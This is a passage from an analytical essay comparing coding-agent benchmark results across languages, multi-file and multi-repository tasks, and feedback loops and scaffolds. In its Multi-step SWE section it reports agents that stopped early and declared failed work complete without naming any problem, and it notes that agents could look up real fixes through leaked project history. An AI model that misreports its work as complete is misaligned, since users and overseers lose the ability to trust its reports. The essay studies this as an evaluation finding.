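Rust itself does cause some failures. When Xiang and colleagues sorted the compiler errors agents made on Rust-SWE-bench, 32.6% came from Rust's types and traits (a trait is a declaration of what a type can do). Another 43.7% came from not knowing how the project fits together, such as importing something from the wrong place. In one task, about a crash in the game engine Bevy, the agent wrote a small program to reproduce the crash, but the program didn't compile because it lacked the right imports. An agent can make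 the same mistake in Python. Agents fix many of these errors before they finish, so the percentages aren't shares of final failures, but they do suggest that trouble with an unfamiliar project is at least as common as trouble with the language.

### Sixty tasks per language

A fairer comparison would collect issues the same way in every language, including Python. SWE-PolyBench (2025) does this for Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) does it for 20 languages. An agent worked out how to install each project and run its tests, three models judged whether each issue was clear, and a script checked that the test results were stable. This produced 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories, so no single project dominates.

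To see how hard the tasks were, they drew 60 at random in each of five languages and ran seven models on them three times each, all with the same simple scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall:

| Language | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% confidence interval | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36.1% | 24.0–48.3% | 24.0% |
| Rust | 28.9% | 18.4–39.4% | 21.1% |
| JavaScript | 26.7% | 16.0–37.3% | 23.7% |
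| Scala | 19.4% | 11.0–27.9% | 8.8% |
| Go | 15.0% | 7.3–22.7% | 13.2% |

Python still leads, but its lead over Rust is 7 points instead of 36. Averaged across the seven models, its lead over Rust is 3 points, and Python and JavaScript are level. Three of the models, including GPT-5.2, did better in JavaScript than in Python. A newer model and a fairer collection of tasks could each have shrunk the gap, and we can't separate their effects using these results.

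The intervals are wide. For Opus 4.5, the intervals in Python and Go don't overlap, but they miss each other by only 1.3 points. For the other six models they do overlap. Two overlapping intervals can still belong to a real difference, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Opus 4.5's Python score has a standard error of 6.2 points and its Go score one of 3.9, which gives the difference a standard error of

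$$\sqrt{6.2^2 + 3.9^2} \approx 7.3$$

The 21.1-point gap between Python and Go therefore has a 95% interval of about 7 to 35 points. The same calculation for Python and Scala gives 2 to 31 points, which excludes zero even though their intervals in the table overlap. For Python and Rust it gives −9 to 23 points. Sixty tasks per language are enough to show that Opus 4.5 did worse on these Go tasks than on these Python tasks for some reason other than chance, but not whether it is worse in Rust. Halving the width of the intervals would take about 240 tasks per language.

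All seven models were also tested on the same 60 Go issues. If those issues happened to be hard, all seven would score low, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Some tasks are also unfair, and the unfair ones may not be spread evenly across languages. Badertdinov and colleagues found tests that require a function name that the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with another name fails. They labelled the tasks that had flaws like this, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 4% of those within three tries, compared with 34% of the rest.

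This might hurt Go more than Python. Go tests usually belong to the same package as the code and can call its internal functions directly. If one test calls a function that doesn't exist under that name, none of the package's tests compile, so they all fail. In Python, a wrong name often breaks only the tests that use it. Counting the flawed tasks by language would show whether this matters.

### Scores in late 2026

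Models from 2026 have closed most of the gap on SWE-bench Multilingual. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) combined its 300 issues with 50 Python issues from SWE-bench Verified and ran 11 models on them with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The table compares two of these models and the average of all 11 with Khandpur's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the SWE-agent scaffold, and its Python score is for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

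| Language | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 63% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 68.4% |
| Rust | 58.1% | 93.0% | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Java | 53.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| PHP | 48.8% | 74.4% | 76.7% | 68.3% |
| Ruby | 43.2% | 70.5% | 68.2% | 64.7% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 34.9% | 79.1% | 81.4% | 66.6% |
| Go | 31.0% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 52.8% |
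| C and C++ | 28.6% | 81.0% | 71.4% | 70.1% |

Python now ranks in the middle of the languages by score. All 11 models scored higher in Rust than in Python, by 10 points on average. C and C++ were Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worst languages, but GPT 5.5 scored higher in them than in Python. The issues in each language are the same as in 2025, so the change must come from the models and scaffolds. The 2025 ranking was therefore a poor guide to which languages would stay hard.

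Zheng and colleagues found that a flaw in the test environments had made the gap look smaller than it was. The Python environments removed the part of a project's history that came after the issue, but those for the other languages kept it, so an agent could look up the real fix, sometimes by using a pull request number in the task description. When the team removed this history, Opus 4.7's score on the 300 non-Python issues fell by 8 points and Kimi K2.6's by 5. The scores in the table come from the cleaned environments, but older scores on this benchmark may be too high in every language except Python.

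Newer models score higher still. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, resolved an average of 96.6% of the 300 issues over five runs, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, which cites Anthropic's system card (the document that describes the model's tests). About 10 issues were left unresolved. If all 10 were in Go, the model would still have resolved 76% of the Go issues. Even if it resolved every Python issue, its Python score would be less than 4 points above its average on these 300 issues, compared with a 20-point lead in 2025.

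When a model solves nearly all of a benchmark, the scores can't show much about differences between languages. Many of this benchmark's issues are also several years old, so the fixes may be in newer models' training data. The 96.6% result is good evidence that models can now handle small, clearly described issues in nine languages, but weak evidence about harder work.

Go was the worst language for all 11 models. *SWE-Trail* (2026) trains coding agents on records of earlier attempts, and three versions of its agent resolved 34–37% of the Go issues in SWE-bench Multilingual and 71–75% of the Rust ones. These are the same 42 Go issues, so this isn't independent evidence. Badertdinov and colleagues' Go tasks are a separate sample, and so are those in *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where the agent has to write a test that reproduces a reported bug instead of fixing the bug. Across its 12 combinations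 of method and model, scores were always above the all-language average for Python and below it for Go and C++. Because several samples show the same pattern, the low Go scores are probably not due to one team's choice of issues. They could still be due to how Go projects write their tests rather than to any weakness in the models' Go.

Multi-SWE-bench's public results could show whether the 36-point gap between Python and Rust has closed, but they are incomplete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* collects the results of 82 systems on 2,078 of the benchmark's issues, and only 33% of the possible system-issue pairs have a result. Many teams evidently tested only some of the issues, so the Rust and Python averages may describe different systems. A fair comparison would have to use only systems that attempted both languages.

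On longer tasks, Python's lead depends on the measure of success. *LoLBench* (2026) asks agents to implement proposals for substantial new parts of large software systems. The best of its 28 agents completed 32.0% of the Python tasks, but the best rates in Java, Go, Rust, and C and C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent completed a TypeScript task. On average across the agents, however, the share of fail-to-pass tests passed was higher in C and C++ (48.5%) and Rust (46.3%) than in Python (31.7%), TypeScript (21.7%), Go (13.5%) and Java (6.0%).

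In Rust the agents passed more of the tests than in Python but finished fewer of the tasks. This could happen if the Rust tasks have more tests each, since the resolved rate gives no partial credit and would then exaggerate Python's lead. The last part of a Rust task could also be especially hard, for example because a small type error can affect many files. In either case, Python's lead in completed tasks doesn't show that the agents write better Python than Rust.

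## What changes when a task spans several files?

A task in a real project may only require changing one line in one file. When a change spans several files, the model also has to find every place that needs changing and make the new pieces fit together. Models succeed less often when the reference fix spans more files. But these fixes also tend to be longer and harder, so it is difficult to tell how much of the drop comes from the number of files.

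### A renamed parameter in three files

Take a small shop program in Python (an invented example). The file `pricing.py` defines a function `total(items, tax)`. The file `invoice.py` calls it with `total(items, tax=0.2)`. The file `report.py` first puts its settings in a dictionary, `options = {"tax": 0.2}`, and then passes them all at once with `total(rows, **options)`. A maintainer wants a coding agent to rename `tax` to `tax_rate`. If the program were a single short file, the agent would see everything it had to change. With three files, it can fail at any of four steps:

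1. Find the files. A search for `tax=` finds `invoice.py` but misses `report.py`, where the name is only a piece of text in a dictionary. A search for `total(` finds both, plus unrelated functions such as `subtotal(`.
2. Use code defined elsewhere. `report.py` needs the exact new name from `pricing.py`. An agent that has lost track of that file may write `taxrate` or `rate`.
3. Keep the interface consistent. An interface is the set of names and types through which pieces of code use each other. If the agent updates two of the three files, each edited file looks right, but the third still passes a name that no longer exists.
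4. Build and test the whole project. Python notices a wrong parameter name only when it runs the call. The tests for `pricing.py` would pass, so an agent that ran only those would stop with the report broken.

The difficulty also depends on the language. In C, this change couldn't break the other files, because callers pass values by position and never use the parameter's name. A closer equivalent in C would be renaming a field in a record that three files use. If the agent built the whole project, the compiler would report the places that still had the old name, which would save the agent much of the searching.

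A task that spans more files gives an agent more chances to fail, even if coordinating the edits adds no difficulty. An agent that gets each file right 90% of the time, independently, will get a whole three-file task right only about 73% of the time.

### Functions, classes and completion across files

*Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 Python projects. The model writes the body of each function, and the project's tests check the result. The best models of the time solved more than 90% of HumanEval, which consists of isolated functions, but none of the ten models tested on REPOCOD solved more than 30% of it.

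Reliance on code elsewhere in the same file or project can't explain the whole gap. More than half of REPOCOD's functions have such dependencies, but around two fifths need nothing from the rest of the project. A model that solved those at its HumanEval rate would have scored about 36% even if it failed all the others. So the models also did much worse on REPOCOD's self-contained functions than on HumanEval, probably because functions in real projects are longer and do more.

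Classes are an intermediate case. A class groups several functions with the data they share, so its parts have to be consistent with each other, but they can all be in one file. In the GeneBench experiment, before any code was rewritten, models repaired the single-file Python classes in ClassEval only about half as often as the functions in HumanEval.

Another group of benchmarks tests completion, where the model fills in the next piece of a half-written file. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a web shop in which the file that handles orders imports a function from another file to look up a user. To complete the code, the model needs information about what the other file provides. RepoBench, one such benchmark, covers Python and Java and uses newer projects for testing than for training, which reduces contamination. The survey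 also reports that RepoCoder, a method that draws on the whole repository, did better than the alternatives in 90% of tests on another benchmark, RepoEval. This suggests that models often fail at completion because they lack the right context.

RepoBench scores can't be compared with HumanEval scores, because RepoBench measures how closely a completion matches the line the developer wrote. A correct line with a different variable name counts as a miss. Some RepoEval tasks use unit tests, so scores on those tasks are closer in kind to HumanEval's pass@1.

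### Repository-level tasks with one-file fixes

*BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of broader tasks, reports that the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified touch 1.3 files on average. Every fix touches at least one file, so at least 70% of them must touch exactly one. For those issues, the agent still has to find the file in a large project, and may have to read several others to understand it, but it doesn't have to keep edits in different files consistent. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore mostly evidence about small changes in large projects.

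Newer benchmarks have much larger changes:

| Benchmark | Size of the reference changes |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.3 files on average |
| SWE-GPU-Bench | 3.7 files and 179 lines on average |
| WideSWE | Median of 13 files and 416 lines, including tests and documentation |
| CrossSWE | More than ten files in 56% of tasks, more than 200 lines in 67% |

The size of the reference change measures a task's scope better than the size of the agent's change. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports that developers' fixes averaged about 1.25 files, while OpenHands edited more than five in one set of runs, many of them new files. An agent can therefore change several files when the task requires only one.

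### Resolved rates by number of files

*Multi-SWE-bench* reports that performance drops on issues whose fixes span several files. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-GPU-Bench*, using 417 tasks from 30 projects that run code on graphics processors. These projects often combine Python with C++ and CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++ for its chips, and more than half of the tasks involve changes in at least two languages.

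The team used two settings. In one, an agent explored the project, edited it and ran the compiler and tests. In the other, the model received the full text of the files that the reference fix changes and had a single attempt, with no compiler or tests. The table shows how two models from 2025 did on tasks with small and large fixes:

| Model and setting | Fix changes 1–2 files | Fix changes 5 or more files |
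|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex as an agent | 37.5% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex, files provided, one attempt | 24.6% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, files provided, one attempt | 17.7% | 4.0% |

GPT-5.1-Codex's success rate fell by 80% when it was given the right files and by 43% when it worked as an agent, which suggests that finding the files wasn't the main problem. Without a compiler, models often made edits whose types or function definitions didn't match across files. An agent can see such errors and fix them. It can also read files that the reference fix doesn't change, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

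The newest models rarely make errors that stop the code from compiling. GPT-6 Astra's changes compiled on every task in both settings, but it resolved only 49.2% of the tasks with the files provided and 58.3% as an agent. An agent that fails 42% of these tasks would thus get a perfect score on Kjellberg's measure, the compile rate. Code that compiles can also still contain mismatches between files, since a wrong name in the Python part would appear only when that code ran.

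*MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of issues in mobile apps, reports an even steeper drop. When a search tool chose the files for the model, success was close to zero on tasks that needed changes to four or more files, and exactly zero on those that needed six to ten. Providing the right files barely helped with the larger tasks. But models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 solved fewer than 10% of even the simpler tasks, so a drop was hard to measure. The models also could not explore the project or test their changes, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

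### Files, length and difficulty

A fix that covers six files usually has more lines than a one-file fix, and the issue behind it may be harder to understand. *Multi-SWT-Bench*, where agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs, provides some evidence that length isn't the main reason multi-file tasks are harder. Most agents did worse on bugs whose fixes changed several files, but the length of the fix had no consistent effect. However, writing a test for a bug is a different task from fixing it, and a long fix may be easy to test.

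*Kozuchi Agent* reports that its repair system, mentioned in the previous section, resolved 81.7% of the SWE-bench Verified issues where its patch changed one to four lines, and 41.7% where the patch changed more than 100 lines. Patch length was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how difficult each issue had been for other systems. Hard issues may merely happen to attract long patches. But if long changes are a reason why an issue is hard for every system, adjusting for difficulty also removes the effect of length, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

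Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed a far larger set of 45,769 issue-fixing tasks, mostly in Python. The open model Qwen3-Coder had attempted each task several times with OpenHands. Al-Haque and Johnson used features of the reference fix, the repository and the wording of the prompt to train a statistical model that predicts which tasks the agent would solve at least once.

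They scored the predictions by AUC, here the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen solved task as easier than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording only | 0.599 |
| Repository only | 0.839 |
| Reference fix only | 0.846 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The three most important features were the number of lines deleted, the number of separate blocks of changes, and the average distance between those blocks within the files. The number of files wasn't among them. Ten scattered edits in one long file may therefore be as hard for an agent as edits in several files, since in both cases it has to find many places and coordinate the changes.

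The AUC for repository features is probably too high. Al-Haque and Johnson split tasks randomly between training and testing, so tasks from one project could appear in both. Features such as the exact number of files can then identify a project, and the model can learn the agent's success rate on that project without learning anything about the effect of size. Also, about four fifths of the tasks come from SWE-smith, a collection of artificial bugs inserted into working code. Features that distinguish these bugs from real issues would predict success even if those features had no effect on difficulty.

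Vague instructions may still do harm despite the weak result for prompt wording. The wording features mostly describe grammar, such as how many pronouns a sentence has, and a grammatically simple issue can still omit a crucial requirement. Wording mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty, where at least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks.

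None of these studies varies the number of files while holding the rest of the task fixed. This would be possible with GeneBench, because one of its rewrites moves code into a separate file. Testing models before and after applying only that rewrite would measure the effect of an extra file with the same length, tests and instructions.

### Changes in several repositories

Some changes span several repositories. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 features and bug fixes that required coordinated changes in two or three related open-source repositories. Agents also had access to up to 20 other repositories from the same family, so they had to work out which ones to change. One task required adding a feature to the Go, Python and Ruby software kits for Sentry, an error-tracking service. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the Codex scaffold, changed only the Go kit.

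This was the best of seven combinations of model and scaffold, and it solved 42.5% of the tasks. Its success rate for individual repositories was much higher:

| Repositories to change | Tasks | Repositories correct | Expected task success if repositories were independent | Actual task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 107 | 63.1% | 39.8% | 43.0% |
| Three | 13 | 66.7% | 29.6% | 38.5% |

The fourth column is the repository rate squared or cubed. The agent did slightly better than that, presumably because a task that is easy in one repository tends to be easy in the other. The rule that every part must be right is therefore enough to explain the fall from 63% of repositories to 43% of two-repository tasks. Any added difficulty from coordination would already be included in the 63%, since a repository can fail because its code doesn't match the code in the other one.

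To look for that effect, the team gave the agent the same instructions for 89 of the tasks but had it work on each repository in a separate run. It solved 32 tasks this way and 36 when it worked on all the repositories together. Twelve tasks succeeded only in the joint runs and eight only in the separate runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Separate runs did better on bug fixes (13 against 10 of 29) and worse on features (19 against 26 of 60). They helped mainly with repositories that the agent had failed to touch in a joint run. Of these, 60% succeeded in a separate run, compared with 9% of those it had changed incorrectly.

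In 26 of its 69 failures, the agent never recognised that a particular change was necessary, and in two it recognised a necessary change but didn't make it. In the other 41, it edited every required repository but got something wrong. In one of these, the sender and receiver of an error report both treated the error's name as plain text, as did the agent's own tests, although the task required structured information.

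*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark of this kind in November, with 171 tasks in 13 languages. All but six tasks involve exactly two repositories. In one task, the login service oauth2-proxy merged several login cookies (small pieces of data that a website stores in a browser) into one line of its reply, and the gateway Higress passed them on in that form, so users couldn't stay logged in. The fix has to keep the cookies separate in both programs.

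The team used tests to verify that each task needed every change. For a task with two repositories, it ran the tests with neither fixed, only the first fixed, only the second fixed, and both fixed. It kept the task only if the tests failed in the first three cases and passed in the fourth. SWE-bench's construction has no such check for a fix that covers several files, so the tests might pass without the changes to some of those files.

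GPT-6.1 Sol did best, solving 58.5% of the tasks. Chen, Shi and colleagues compare this with its 75.2% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks in single repositories, and conclude that joint development adds substantial challenges. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap could equally come from the size of the changes or the choice of projects.

A better comparison uses the same repositories. The team split the 165 two-repository tasks into 330 tasks that each required a change on one side only, while keeping both repositories available:

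| Model | Both sides | One side | Both sides, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 64.6% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 61.8% | 38.2% |

The last column squares the one-side rate, which gives the rate for both sides if success on each were independent. If a model always succeeded or failed on both sides together, its rate for both would equal its rate for one. The actual results are much closer to that upper limit than to the squared rate, so coordination is unlikely to add much difficulty. The comparison is useful because it holds the projects, scaffold and model fixed, though not length, since half of a task is also shorter. The first column also includes the six tasks with more than two repositories, but these can shift GPT-6.1 Sol's rate by only about two points.

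The most common cause of failure was inconsistency between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces or data formats. This category, which also includes related build failures, accounted for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, or roughly 18% of all its tasks. The abstract presents 44.2% as a general figure, but the shares reported for three other models range from 29.2% to 41.2%. The team selected tasks that need matching changes in different repositories, so many mistakes were bound to appear where the repositories interact, including some that began as an ordinary error in one of them.

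Vague instructions are less of a problem in CrossSWE than in WideSWE because CrossSWE's task descriptions state the behaviour required across the repositories. The agent also receives only the repositories involved, so it can't fail by overlooking one among 20 others. That may partly explain why CrossSWE's best score is higher than WideSWE's, though the models tested on it are also newer.

### Five to fifteen steps on the same code

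Real projects grow through a series of requests, each starting from the result of the last. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) contains 69 such tasks in nine languages. Each is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and every step has its own tests and a time limit of two to four hours. One chain starts with writing a Lua 5.1 interpreter in Java and continues with upgrades up to Lua 5.5. The agent keeps working on its own code, including any mistakes, and a chain counts as solved only if every step passes.

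Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps but solving only 18.5% of the chains, and 38 of the 69 chains were not solved by any model. A typical chain has eight steps, so if the model had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would solve about 1% of chains. The actual rate is far higher because successes and failures cluster. Across the nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

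Errors that carry forward are one likely reason. In most chains, the tests for later steps also check earlier behaviour, so an unfixed mistake can make every later step fail. But a hard chain would also produce a run of failures, even if every step started from correct code. To separate these causes, researchers could start each step from the reference solution for the steps before it, which Zeng and colleagues name as future work. *ChainSWE* (2026), which links real bug fixes in overlapping code, also scores individual bugs and whole chains separately.

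The number of files doesn't distinguish these tasks. Some first steps are very large, such as writing a PHP interpreter, which takes about 37,000 lines of C in the reference solution. In 45% of its runs, Opus 5.5 failed at least one step in the first fifth of the chain, before errors had much time to accumulate.

The agents also stopped early. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit, and in 52% of failed steps the agent reported that the work was complete without naming any problem. In a web page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests but got the size of certain elements wrong. The public tests had two cases of that kind and the hidden tests had 22. Agents that passed the same steps were more likely to compare their work with an independent reference, such as the original program. The failure resembles that of the agent in the shop example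 that runs only the tests for `pricing.py`, although here the missing checks concern the specification and not another file.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on SWE-GPU-Bench (58.0% to 55.3%), CrossSWE (58.5% to 52.6%) and Multi-step SWE (10.1% to 6.5%). Each gap could be due to chance, and the two models used different scaffolds on SWE-GPU-Bench. The two best models on Multi-step SWE ranked differently on different kinds of work. Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of the runs that required making existing code faster, compared with 34.7% for Opus 5.5, but only 1.3% of those that required upgrading a program through successive versions, compared with 8.8%. Each figure comes from 18 or 20 chains with four runs per chain, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

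## Does a method that helps in one language help in others?

Most papers on code-generating models report how much a method, such as a prompt, scaffold or way of training, raises a score. This effect is more likely than the score itself to hold in a new language, but it can also shrink, disappear or become negative.

### Why the same method can help in one language and hurt in another

Suppose a model solves a share *p* of the tasks without the method. The method rescues a share *r* of the tasks that the model would have failed, and spoils a share *h* of those that it would have solved. The score then changes by

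$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,h$$

A method can raise a model's score in one language and lower it in another, even if it works the same way in both. For example, a hypothetical method might turn half of the model's failures into successes and a tenth of its successes into failures. In a language where the model already solves 50% of the tasks, this method raises the score by 20 percentage points. In a language where the model already solves 90%, it lowers the score by 4 points.

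For a loop that stops at the first success, like the one in Kjellberg's C study, *h* is zero. The gain still depends on how often the model fails without the loop. If the loop fixes half of the failures, it adds 25 points in the first language and 5 in the second.

The room for improvement differs between languages. In *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), Kharma, Choi and colleagues had five models write programs for 200 tasks in Python, Java, C++ and C. The programs compiled and worked more often in Python and Java than in C and C++, so a repair loop would have had more to fix in C and C++.

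The shares *r* and *h* can change too. One language's compiler may give clearer error messages than another's, or catch mistakes that in another language appear only when the program runs. A scaffold designed for one language may also include tools that work badly in others.

### The same feedback in Python and Java

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, tested the same feedback loop in Python and Java. They ran four models on 450 LeetCode problems in both languages and kept the 32 problems that the models failed most often. Each model then had up to ten attempts at those 32. After a failed attempt, it received the compiler's message, the runtime error, or a failed test with the expected and actual output. If the program was too slow or used too much memory, the model was told to make it more efficient.

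The table counts failed attempts across all four models. An attempt counts as improved if the next program passed more tests, even if that program was still wrong.

| Type of failure | Python attempts | Improved | Java attempts | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't compile | 0 | – | 17 | 88% |
| Stopped with an error | 29 | 83% | 17 | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 572 | 34% | 612 | 35% |
| Too slow | 118 | 19% | 112 | 21% |
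| Too much memory | 8 | 38% | 4 | 25% |
| All | 727 | 33% | 762 | 34% |

The overall rates are almost the same in the two languages. The only large gap is in programs that stopped with an error, and it is mostly due to GPT-4.1-mini, which produced 10 of the 17 Java cases and improved none of them.

The choice of model mattered far more than the language. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, improved 52–60% of their wrong answers, compared with 24–31% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. The four models also ranked in the same order in both languages.

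This study reproduced the size of the effect, at least for two popular languages on contest problems. However, most of the feedback had little to do with the language, since a failed test gives much the same information in Python as in Java. The study also did not compare these results with fresh attempts made without feedback. Because it picked problems that models had failed, some later attempts would have done better even without feedback.

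### A second attempt at the same web application

*Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) tested whole projects rather than short problems. The study used three versions of a course-management website, written in Python, JavaScript and PHP from one specification. Tests exposed 26 security flaws across the three versions, and ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each tried to fix every flaw. If the first attempt failed, the model got a second attempt with the test result and, if it had not already seen them, more of the project's files. A fix counted only if the security test passed and no working feature broke.

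The second attempt helped in all six combinations of model and language, by 23 to 57 points. The table adds the two models together:

| Language | Attempted fixes | Fixed after one attempt | Fixed after up to two | Gain | Share of failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 14 | 3 | 10 | 50 points | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| JavaScript | 26 | 10 | 19 | 35 points | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| PHP | 12 | 3 | 8 | 42 points | 5 of 9 (56%) |

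JavaScript has the smallest gain in points, but the models had fixed the most flaws there on the first attempt. The share of failures rescued (*r* in the formula) is nearly the same in all three languages. With so few flaws, the similarity could easily be a coincidence, and the flaws differ between the three versions.

The positive change is weak evidence that the method helps, because the model made a second attempt only after a failure. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempt, as in Kjellberg's study, or from the extra files the model could see here.

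### What compilers tell a model

Neither study provides much evidence about compiler messages, the feedback Kjellberg's team used. Work on single languages suggests that how useful these messages are depends on how much the compiler checks and how well it identifies the cause of an error.

Python has no equivalent of gcc, so researchers use static analysis, which examines code without running it. CoCoGen, described in *Iterative Refinement of Project-Level Code Context for Precise Code Generation* (Bi, Wan and colleagues, 2024), uses it to find places where new code doesn't match the rest of a Python project, then has the model fix them. On code that depends on the rest of the project, CoCoGen improved on the models alone by over 80%. This is a relative gain, so it may be only a few percentage points if the models started from a low score. It can't be compared directly with Kjellberg's gains,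 which are in percentage points and concern compiling.

Static analysis also misses some mistakes in Python. Because Python is a dynamic language, *ProjAgent* (2026), another system for writing code within a project, reports a problem to the model only after confirming it. It therefore leaves out some mistakes that a C compiler would report.

Rust's compiler checks a lot more, but its messages can be misleading. *AdaTrans* (2026), a tool for translating C into Rust, deals with errors about lifetimes, the periods during which references to a piece of memory are valid. The compiler reports such an error where the code breaks a lifetime rule, which may be far from the design decision that caused it. If a model responds to the message that a list was "dropped here while still borrowed" by editing only that line, it may leave the real mistake in place.

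*SafeTrans* (2025), which also translates C into Rust, found that many of the most frequent errors remained common after several rounds of plain compiler feedback. The team then wrote instructions and examples for each type of error, and Llama 3 fixed over 60% of the common errors they targeted. Across models, the average fix rate was about 55% for mismatched types and 59% for missing traits. *RustMap* (2025) reports that an earlier method for repairing Rust errors, which combined prompting techniques with repeated feedback, reached about 74% at best.

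These percentages show that a loop with plain compiler messages can leave many errors unfixed in Rust. They don't show that Rust errors are harder to fix than C errors, because they are percentages of errors, while Kjellberg's team counted programs. Much of the improvement in *SafeTrans* came from advice that applies only to Rust, so a developer would have to write new advice for another language.

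Types in Idris can state facts about values, for example that two lists have the same length, so the compiler can catch mistakes that most languages leave to tests. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested GPT-5 in Idris and concluded that compiler feedback matters more there than feedback from running the program. On LeetCode problems in Python, by contrast, all the feedback came from running the program.

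Within a larger project, even clear error messages may not be enough. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B add error handling to existing code, with up to four rounds of compiler and test feedback. The feedback helped with both prompts tested, but the basic prompt still scored 11.75 points lower than the one that added relevant context from the project. A compiler can report that a function doesn't exist, but it usually can't identify which of the project's other functions the model should have used.

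Feedback loops have helped in every other language covered here, as they did in C. The size of the gain in C probably isn't typical, though, because Kjellberg's team tested many small models whose C programs often failed to compile. In Zhang and Kothari's Java runs, only 17 of 762 failures were compile errors, so a perfect compiler loop would have dealt with about 2% of them. A larger gain is plausible in Rust or Idris, where there are more errors for the compiler to catch, but nobody seems to have run the same compiler-only loop across these languages.

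### Two scaffolds in eight languages

Scaffolds can change sign more easily than loops, because a developer uses one scaffold instead of another and can lose issues that the other would have resolved. *Multi-SWE-bench* ran the same models in OpenHands and SWE-agent, which both let a model explore a project and run commands over many turns. The table shows the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Language | Issues | OpenHands | SWE-agent | Lead of OpenHands |
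|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 52.2% | 45.8% | +6.4 points |
| Java | 128 | 21.9% | 23.4% | −1.6 |
| TypeScript | 224 | 2.2% | 11.2% | −8.9 |
| JavaScript | 356 | 5.1% | 4.8% | +0.3 |
| Go | 428 | 7.5% | 5.4% | +2.1 |
| Rust | 239 | 15.9% | 6.7% | +9.2 |
| C | 128 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0 |
| C++ | 129 | 14.7% | 11.6% | +3.1 |

Someone who compared the two methods in Python would have picked OpenHands, but in TypeScript it resolved 5 issues while the other method resolved 25. The lead changes by about 15 points between Python and TypeScript. The other method also leads in Java, but by only two issues, which could easily be chance.

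The ranking of the two scaffolds in TypeScript also changes with the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous version, OpenHands did better, with 11.6% against 8.0% for the other scaffold. Oddly, the stronger model resolved only 5 issues in OpenHands, down from 26, and I would guess the cause is a practical problem rather than a lack of skill in TypeScript. The interface library Material UI supplies 174 of the 224 issues, so a single problem with that project could produce most of the gap.

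In TypeScript, SWE-agent did better than OpenHands with seven of the nine models, worse with one, and the same with one. In Python, OpenHands led with five models and SWE-agent with four, so the better agent there depends on the model.

A third scaffold, Agentless, shows a clearer bias towards Python. It takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code and then repairing it, rather than letting the model choose its next step. In Python, it was the best of the three scaffolds for eight of the nine models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it beat OpenHands by 42.4% to 39.0% in Python, but it lost in five of the other seven languages and tied in two.

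The team changed Agentless to move it to other languages. The original gave the model outlines of the files, but these are hard to extract in some languages, so the adapted version gave it the files' full text. The team also removed the step that chooses between several patches, because that step would have needed test tools for every language. In some TypeScript projects, the list of files alone was too long for the model to read. In some JavaScript projects, the parser missed functions written in a common short form. Comparing its results across languages therefore also compares different versions of the method, some of them worse than the original.

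OpenHands also needed a fix because it turned tabs into spaces when it recorded changes, which made some patches impossible to apply. This mattered especially in Go, where code is normally indented with tabs. Before the fix, OpenHands could have failed on a Go issue that the model had solved.

The Rust result is the best supported. OpenHands also led on the 500 Rust issues that Xiang and colleagues collected, by 6 points rather than 9. The two Rust collections may overlap, since both draw on popular projects such as the search tool ripgrep.

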